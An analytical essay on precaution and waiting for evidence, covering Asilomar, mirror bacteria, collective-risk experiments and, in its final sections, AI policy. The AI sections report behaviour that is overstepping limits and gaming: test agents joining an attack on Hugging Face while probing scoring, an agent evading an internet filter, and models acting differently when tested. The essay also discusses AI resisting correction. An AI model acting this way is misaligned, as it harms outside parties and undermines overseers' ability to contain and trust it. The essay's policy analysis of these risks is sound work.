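To test the fear, a team from the National Institutes of Health then put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Other experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not easily become a cause of epidemics. The institutes relaxed the guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

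The delay made some research harder. In 1978 a team from Harvard University that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to fly to a military laboratory in England to find a room secure enough. The Californian company Genentech avoided the restriction by making the gene from chemicals, and diabetics were using its insulin by 1983. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later considered the alarm a mistake.

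Given what the signatories knew, Watson's verdict is too harsh. The moratorium stopped only two kinds of experiment, for less than a year, and preserved a choice that a release might have removed. The guidelines are easier to criticise, since they covered much harmless work and took years to relax. But unlike with the permission for leaded petrol, somebody was paying for research that could justify changing the guidelines, and the officials in charge could change them quickly.

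Asilomar is weaker evidence that voluntary restraint works in general. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and their directors knew one another. The meeting also left biological weapons off its agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme that would use the same techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

### Mirror life

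Biologists have since asked for a longer halt to a much more distant technology, mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, but chemists have made mirror proteins and mirror DNA, which might be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes can hardly break them down.

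In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and a 299-page technical report set out their reasons. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once hoped to make a mirror organism themselves, but changed their minds because of their own analysis. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists thought a hardy strain could infect people, animals and plants and spread without limit.

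One estimate put mirror life at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives a range of ten to 30 years. Even with that much time, waiting for mature evidence is a poor plan, because the decisive evidence could come only from the organism itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, gives this as the main reason to act before the organism exists. Containment might also become impossible as soon as an experiment first succeeds, and there may be few reliable warning signs before then.

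One objection is that the danger may be much smaller than the warning suggests. A mirror bacterium would find less food than an ordinary one, since it couldn't digest most sugars and proteins. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article on kz24.news, British government advisers have also pointed out that the features that hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might make it worse at infecting cells. Researchers can safely study parts of this question by measuring how well ordinary bacteria grow on the few nutrients that have no left or right form, or how immune cells react to mirror proteins. Reassuring results would weaken the argument for restraint, but they couldn't show how a whole organism would behave in a forest, so this case can't be settled as easily as the one about *E. coli*.

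Another objection is that a ban could spread to useful research. A laboratory that wants mirror proteins for drugs may want a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in cells, but building one would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) proposes permitting mirror molecules and forbidding only organisms that reproduce. This limit is clear, but it applies only at the last step. Forbidding mirror ribosomes as well would give more warning but would also block more drug research.

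The mechanism rests on established biology, and some laboratories had made a mirror cell their goal. Both facts weigh against the objection Nordmann might raise, that the argument treats a hypothetical as if it were already real. Restraint also requires little sacrifice now, because nobody sells, uses or depends on mirror organisms. It will become harder if companies begin to invest in them, so the proposal is attractive partly because it comes early.

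Most of the activity since 2024 has been advice. In 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned that mirror cells might spread past natural barriers, and specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss regulation. RAND recommended that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, since an agreement among allies alone might provoke a race. The Straits Times called for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. So far, difficult chemistry and the researchers' own reluctance are the main things holding back work on mirror cells. Researchers can easily revise a voluntary halt if the danger turns out to be small, but they can break it just as easily.

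### How often are alarms false?

Critics of precaution say that governments often act against dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked this against 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. They counted a case only if a government had regulated as a precaution and later evidence showed that the regulation was unnecessary. Four cases qualified:

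- the American campaign against swine flu in 1976;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on food irradiation;
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize.

In most of the others, they found that the danger was real, that scientists still disagreed about it, that no government had regulated it, or that the complaint was really about one risk replacing another. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected warnings, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

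The swine flu vaccination program was the most harmful of the four. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The expected epidemic never came, and several hundred people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, most of them because of the vaccine. Some advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. Storing it would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm, so the mistake was vaccinating people before the virus spread.

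The count of four is informative because critics of regulation had good reason to put forward their best examples, and most of those didn't hold up. But it can't show how often precautionary measures are needless. To estimate that, researchers would have to start with a list that included measures nobody had complained about. Suppose governments took 1,000 precautionary measures and 300 were pointless. Critics might notice 88 of the 1,000, and later research might confirm only four of those as pointless. The review could have found the same four if only four of the 1,000 were pointless.

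The criteria also keep the count low. A case doesn't count as a false alarm while scientists still disagree about it, and disagreement can last indefinitely if nobody studies a substance after a government bans it. The criteria exclude alarms that never led to regulation, which makes sense for judging regulators, but those alarms still take up attention, as Nordmann complained. They also exclude cases where one risk replaced another, the kind of failure that most worries Sunstein. The rules on recombinant DNA, which many biologists came to see as excessive, are not among the four false alarms.

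The sample of neglected warnings has the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency selected hazards for its first volume in 2001 and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. It presents the project as an illustration of how damaging the misuse or neglect of precaution can be. Such a book would include asbestos and leaded petrol but leave out a chemical that worried a few toxicologists in 1950 and proved harmless. Comparing the number of neglected warnings with the number of false alarms therefore gives better evidence of how people collected the cases than of how the next alarm will turn out.

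### Why groups fail to stop short of a threshold

Even a correct warning may be useless if many people have to act on it together. Economists and psychologists have studied this with games in which a group loses money unless its members together pay enough to avoid a disaster.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the group reached 120 euros, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version. Of the ten groups that played each version, five reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was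 10 per cent.

A player who pays a fair share of 20 euros keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If the group fails, a player who paid nothing keeps an average of 4 euros at the highest risk, 20 at the middle one and 36 at the lowest. Players therefore had good reason to let the group fail when the risk was lowest. But half the groups also missed the target at the highest risk, even though success was plainly better for everyone.

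In an experiment published in 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared two kinds of uncertainty in groups of ten, whose members could avoid a loss if together they contributed enough chips. Some groups knew how many chips were needed but not how large the loss would be, which could be anywhere from 10 to 20 euros each. Others knew the loss but not the threshold, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Uncertainty about the loss made little difference to whether groups cooperated, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

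Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how uncertain the threshold was. They recruited 500 students to play five versions of a game, with ten groups of ten in each version. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents and up to ten expensive ones at 1 euro. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost 15 euros. Before buying, players made nonbinding announcements of what they intended to buy.

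Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips. If you buy only 14, you save 1 euro, lose 5 cents and bring the 15-euro loss on everyone, including yourself. You therefore buy the last chip. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide. One chip fewer raises the chance of disaster by only 1/*R*, which costs you 15/*R* euros on average. Buying the chip is in your own interest only if

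15/*R* > 1 − 0.05,

that is, if *R* is less than about 15.8. For the group, the same chip protects ten people and pays all ten of them, so it is worth buying even when the range is 100 chips wide. The players in that version would all be better off if everybody bought 20, but each gains by leaving the purchase to the others.

| Possible thresholds | What one more dear chip returns to its buyer, on average | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
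|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it decides the outcome | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Groups' chances of escaping fell sharply at the level of uncertainty the calculation predicts. When the threshold lay somewhere between 145 and 155, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance. When the range was 140 to 160, no group had any chance. Knowing the threshold doesn't make cooperation automatic, because buying chips is pointless if nobody else does. But it makes promises believable, since each player who expects the others to buy chips has a selfish reason to buy them too.

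This is discouraging for early warning signals, which would have to locate a threshold very precisely to change behaviour. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested the effect of giving players better information halfway through a game. Groups of six played ten rounds of a game like Milinski's, with a threshold of 120 dollars or an unknown one between 0 and 240. Nine of ten groups reached 120 dollars when they knew the threshold, and three of ten when they didn't. Four of ten reached it when a mid-game warning narrowed the range to between 84 and 156 dollars, and seven of ten when the warning narrowed it to between 108 and 132, though with so few groups the improvement could have been chance.

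In a larger experiment with 750 people in groups of five, Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, found that uncertainty does not always do so much harm. When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, half of what the group owned, every group that knew the threshold reached 100, as did 80 per cent of the groups that knew only that it lay between 50 and 150. When it averaged 150 tokens, 64 per cent of the groups reached that level if they knew the threshold and 28 per cent if they didn't. Knowing the threshold was thus less often enough when more tokens were needed. Some groups learned halfway through that an uncertain threshold was closer than they had thought, and contributed much more from then on, but only 28 to 36 per cent reached 150, depending on how precise the warning was.

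The players were students or online volunteers playing for small sums, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to governments. In most of these games the players also knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier studies treated uncertainty about the threshold as a known probability distribution, which real negotiators seldom have. Hurlstone and colleagues report that cooperation also suffers when players don't know the odds.

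The more important limitation is that players couldn't punish anyone who paid too little. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, as an example of enforcement that can work when fear of a threshold doesn't. It also helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs. American officials calculated that cutting them would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, so the country whose support mattered most didn't face what Barrett and Dannenberg call a prisoners' dilemma.

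Mirror life differs from these games in another way. The threshold is clear to everyone, because an organism either reproduces or doesn't, and that should make an agreement easier to reach. But in the games, generous players can make up for a selfish one by buying extra chips. If one laboratory releases a mirror bacterium, the others can't make up for it through their own restraint. An agreement that nine groups in ten would keep may therefore succeed in the games but fail for mirror life.

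### Harms that leave no record

When early action succeeds, as the town's barrier against the solvent did, it removes the evidence that it was needed, so history is a biased source. Before 2000, programmers around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Little went wrong on 1 January, which could mean that the repairs worked or that they were unnecessary. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But these countries used fewer computers than the United States, and much of their software came from companies that had already repaired it.

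Comparisons of this kind are the best way to detect an averted harm, but they aren't always available. Doctors could compare children with more and less lead in their teeth, but scientists had no second ozone layer to compare with ours. In 2009, NASA scientists instead estimated what the Montreal Protocol had prevented by simulating a world without it, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. The estimate is credible because the chemistry is now well understood. Nobody can make a similar estimate of harm averted by the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, because the experiments it postponed turned out to be safe when people did them, as far as anyone can tell.

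The bias is complete for disasters that would leave no survivors. If 1,000 civilisations each ran a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction per century, and another 1,000 each ran a 50 per cent risk, about 990 of the first group and one of the second would be left after ten centuries. Historians in every surviving civilisation would find no extinction in its past, whichever risk it had run, so humanity's own record was weak support for Fuller.

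Some philosophers dispute this. They think the historians should also count their own existence as evidence, and since 990 safe civilisations survive for every dangerous one, the historians are probably in a safe one. Others reply that nobody could have observed the alternative, so survival is no evidence either way. The dispute is unresolved. Even if the optimists are right, past survival is little reassurance about a new technology, because a thousand years without mirror bacteria are no evidence of how safe the first year with them would be.

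Near misses are more useful because people survive to record them. There were several false missile alarms during the Cold War, including one at NORAD in 1979, and historians can count them. To estimate the risk of nuclear war from that count, they would also need to know how often such an alarm leads to a launch. No launch is on record, but historians could not have recorded one that led to a war nobody survived.

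## The dispute over waiting for evidence about advanced AI

Advanced AI has now had near misses too. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computers. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI discovered only a week after the attack that its agents had probably carried it out.

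Some people take this as evidence that developers can't contain their own systems, and others stress that the failure came to light within days, when the company could still correct it. Governments have to decide what to do about AI while competent people hold both views.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an *evidence dilemma* for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, and this version of his dilemma adds that safeguards can become entrenched too.

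Evidence is slow to arrive partly because developers keep important information to themselves, and partly because test results don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests might miss a dangerous ability. If this trend continues, tests will become less informative as systems become more capable.

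The review appeared in February 2026 and covered research published before December 2025. It concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control. The July attack doesn't refute that, since OpenAI could still act to contain its agents. But a government could not have learned from a yearly review what that summer's systems could do.

Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor have argued for different policies, but all three belonged to the writing group, and Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. They can evidently work together on describing the evidence, so their dispute is largely about what to do while the evidence is weak.

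### Three candidate thresholds

Waiting is dangerous only if people may lose something for good in the meantime. The clearest candidate for such a loss in AI is the release of a model's *weights*, the numbers set in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards, and as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall them. A theft or leak would have the same effect as publication. Whether harm follows depends on what the model can do, how well its possible victims have prepared, and whether somebody else has already released an equally capable model.

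The second candidate is self-sustaining automation of AI research, in which AI systems speed up the work of improving AI so much that each improvement leads to another at least as large. People could stop this by switching off the enormous numbers of computers the research needs, but political lock-in would make it irreversible if the leading companies and countries refused to stop for fear of rivals. Faster progress would also bring other thresholds closer while laws and treaties took as long as ever to make, which is the situation in the first of Kokotajlo's stories about a point of no return.

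A third possible point of no return is dependence. If hospitals, banks and ministries rebuild their work around AI systems and lose the staff who used to do it, switching the systems off could become as harmful as switching off the electricity. People have often reversed ordinary entrenchment of this kind, though slowly, when they had a substitute and someone with the authority to impose it. But a sufficiently capable AI system might also act to prevent people from correcting it, which railway gauges and reactors never did, and a substitute and authority would not be enough to overcome that. The evidence that an AI system might do this is much weaker than the evidence that weights can't be recalled.

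Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that such thresholds exist. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, summarises one as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They argue that a new capability affects the economy only after companies have built products and reorganised their work, which takes years. This is a good argument against a sudden onset of dependence. It is weaker when applied to the release of model weights because, as they accept, an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to reorganise. It is also weaker for AI research, where the companies that build the systems are the first to use them.

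### How a demand for evidence can delay it

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to guard against catastrophic misuse of their largest models. He said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence of such harm.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had arisen. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and it is easier to stop a model from insulting a group of people than to detect subtler prejudice in how it describes them. There is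 also no data on a new kind of disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times, which helped engineers discount warnings before it exploded on its tenth flight.

Companies may even have a reason not to find out whether their systems are dangerous. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer who reports a possible design flaw by email may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. A government that waits for such companies to document a danger could therefore wait a long time.

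They also point to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which delayed regulation by calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a useful warning about companies that profit from doubt, but it doesn't show that the demand for evidence about AI is insincere or that the evidence would confirm the danger. Cigarettes were already killing large numbers of people when the industry asked for more proof, whereas nobody has yet observed a catastrophe from AI.

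Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while *process* regulation limits how they do it, for instance by requiring them to keep records. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which would reduce that ignorance. They list 15 process measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, documenting how to shut a system down and protecting whistleblowers. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, none fully required developers to have outsiders assess their risks.

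These measures are mostly assessment, with some preparation, so they need less evidence to justify them than restraint does. Casper and colleagues are probably right that the cost of registering a model is negligible, but the combined cost of all 15 measures might be significant, particularly if a company had to wait for an outside assessment before every release. They answer that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures, and that a rule covering only very expensive models would spare small companies.

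### Policies that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' targets included a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague to act on. They also complained that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

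Bommasani and a slightly different group have since disclosed such ties and made more specific proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make large companies publish more about their safety practices, and track harm once a system is in use. They would also protect outside researchers. Testing how easily criminals could misuse a model often requires tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, which breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. The group acknowledges that the tobacco industry exploited inconclusive studies, and says policymakers should not remain idle while the evidence is weak.

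The two sides want nearly the same first steps, and a demand for evidence is not necessarily a stalling tactic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommends several kinds of policy for generating evidence because the existing evidence is so limited. It also counts careful analysis of past technologies as evidence, since AI has nothing like medicine's randomised trials. In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and that protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Casper and colleagues could fairly reply that California lost a year of incident reports by waiting.

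Transparency and testing do not determine what to do if the results are alarming or remain unclear. Bommasani's group favours agreeing in advance which findings would lead to which responses. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on what would count as a sign of danger, and doing so makes it harder to change the criteria later.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. They note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

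A trigger must also leave enough time to carry out the planned response, and a milestone chosen because everyone would find it convincing will usually come too late.

### Resilience and the harms of restriction

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the most developed case against early restraint. They call the risk that AI might pursue goals its makers never intended and cause a catastrophe *speculative*, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. For AI, they argue, any such percentage is only a personal judgement, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to derive it from.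 If so, an expected-value calculation is as unreliable as it was for the locust fungus.

They would instead have governments invest in *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power companies can fix weaknesses in their software, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can set up early-warning systems and hire technical experts. Much of this would be useful even if AI never became very dangerous, because human hackers and natural epidemics already exist.

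Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting advanced AI can make matters worse. Licences for building advanced models, or a ban on releasing weights, would leave a few companies in control of the market. If most applications ran on the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere, as creators of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' employees would have the access needed for some kinds of safety research, and defenders could lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Enforcement would also have to become more intrusive as training becomes cheaper.

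In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Restricting the most advanced models can therefore gain only a few months, and they conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience. Whether a few months matter depends on the remedy. They are nearly useless to a legislature, but a software company with early access to a new model might use them to find and repair the worst flaws in its software. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

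Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker for AI that acts against its developers' wishes. They expect ordinary caution to filter such systems out, because a company will give a system important work only after it has behaved well in minor work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them instead, its owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it. But OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test, before anybody had trusted them with anything important. The filter also depends on systems behaving the same way when they aren't being watched, which the findings of Bengio and colleagues put in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They may be right, but this is a forecast, and by their own standard we have little reason to rely on forecasts.

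They also expect experts to keep disagreeing about AI risk, because evidence is unlikely to resolve their differences in outlook. Sarma and colleagues similarly find that people with the same training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. If so, mature evidence may never arrive, and a government that promised to restrain AI once it did might never act, even if the danger was real.

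Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience now and advise governments to be ready to change course, so they aren't proposing to wait. But they would also cautiously promote competition through the open release of models, which makes changing course harder because nobody can recall weights that are already public. They acknowledge that open release might make a very powerful AI harder to control. As in the bacterium example, a government that encourages such releases gives up a quasi-option value. How much it gives up depends on the model, and it is close to nothing for a model no more capable than those already available.

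Resilience has a long lead time as well. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments' efforts so far have been underwhelming because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting a handful of companies needs only an order from the top. Governments therefore have to start on resilience, the remedy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, before they know how much of it they need. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, makes a similar case for building up a government's capacity to respond. It assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and profound uncertainty about which risks AI will bring.

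### Is AI research becoming self-sustaining?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about one of the candidate thresholds. It models AI research as a set of feedback loops in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Each step in a loop has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1 per cent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

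Suppose that making AI 10 per cent better speeds up research by 5 per cent, and that the faster research makes AI another 4 per cent better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The next improvements are 1.6 and 0.64 per cent, and they keep shrinking, so the total levels off at about 17 per cent. If the product were 1.1, the successive improvements would be 10, 11 and 12.1 per cent, and they would keep growing on their own.

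Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might become much better at standard tests of AI research without improving at other valuable work, so rising scores on those tests could be a false alarm.

The terms of this debate can mislead. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's authors complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, uses it for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A loop of AI improving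 AI could become self-sustaining long before such a system exists, while people were still doing part of the work.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why people might not notice when AI research passes a critical threshold. Its model compares the strength of the feedback in self-improvement with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, using a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of AI systems to the next. Research can pass that point before any acceleration is visible, and it can also progress rapidly without reaching it.

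Suppose AI feedback at first adds 1 per cent to the pace of progress, a new generation appears every three months, and feedback's contribution grows by a factor of 1.3 with each generation. After three years feedback adds about 23 per cent, which outsiders might still attribute to larger computers. After five years it adds about 190 per cent, making progress nearly three times as fast as it would be without feedback. A government that waited for a visible acceleration would have let three of the five years go by. The factor wouldn't stay constant in reality, but the example shows why the pace of progress is a poor warning sign. The model is a reason to measure the causes instead, including how much AI contributes to research, how well improvements carry over to the next generation, and how long each generation takes.

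Some of these measurements exist, but mostly inside the companies. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the share rose by as many points in the next six months, it would pass half in about February 2027. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and leading a task under supervision is not quite what Sarma and colleagues mean by automating it. Still, a trigger set at half could leave a government only months to respond.

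Even if AI does a large share of AI research, that doesn't prove that the self-improvement loop is strong. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more AI agents brings more repetition and waste. That is a reason to expect a weak loop, with a low product of elasticities, though the article still predicts socially destabilising changes within a few years.

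More than 20 researchers took a less reassuring view in a paper dated 28 September 2026 about a possible *intelligence explosion*, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in what AI can do. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be automating months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding, which is about how strong the loops are today, not when they will become strong enough.

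The two findings have different implications for the lead-time condition. Mid-2028 is less than two years away. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from a proposal in April 2021 to a law in August 2024, so a government that began drafting a comparable law in October 2026 might have it early in 2030. If the extrapolations are right, and if control becomes much harder after that kind of automation, such a law would come too late. Legislators can adopt rules on incident reporting or access for inspectors faster, so those might come in time. If the loops are still weak and strengthen slowly, there may be time for both the law and these rules. The present strength of the loops alone isn't enough to tell which case is true, so repeated measurements would be more useful to a government than another forecast.

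### Pauses and promises in 2026

Restraint by the companies themselves takes the least time to put into effect, since a developer can stop a training run within hours. Many companies have promised restraint under certain conditions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable.

Such promises are easy to revise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it adopted a new policy without that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But under such a rule, two companies that are level would both continue, even if each would prefer that both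 stopped. The promise would therefore fail in a close race, when a pause might be most useful.

OpenAI paused some training in response to a failure, the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved giving them tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal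 tests.

These pauses could be reversed, and the first one produced some knowledge. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on the July attack. But OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later, and the next escape came 23 days after that. The company may not have learned enough during the pause, or it may not yet have acted on what it learned. Or perhaps only a new run could reveal the weakness in the filter, in which case OpenAI was learning from use, as in the models of how fast to adopt a risky technology. In both pauses, OpenAI alone decided when it knew enough to resume.

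Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious plan on 12 September in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wants to gain an extra year or two through outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. The other two steps depend on rivals, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down.

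An extra year or two helps only if people use it to prepare. Suppose that mid-2028 really is a point of no return and a new law would take effect in early 2030. With one extra year, the law would still be several months late, while two would be enough if legislators began work at once. If governments spent those two years waiting for better evidence and prepared nothing, they would face the same problem in 2030. The slowdown would also have delayed any benefits of the new systems, including tools for defenders.

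The evaluators are the easiest part of the proposal to defend, because they could produce evidence whether or not anybody slowed down. How much the public learned would depend on the terms they worked under. Bommasani's group asks outside testers to state how long they had, what access they got, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results. An evaluator who can't publish such results may help the company correct a fault, but governments are left waiting for evidence the company already has.
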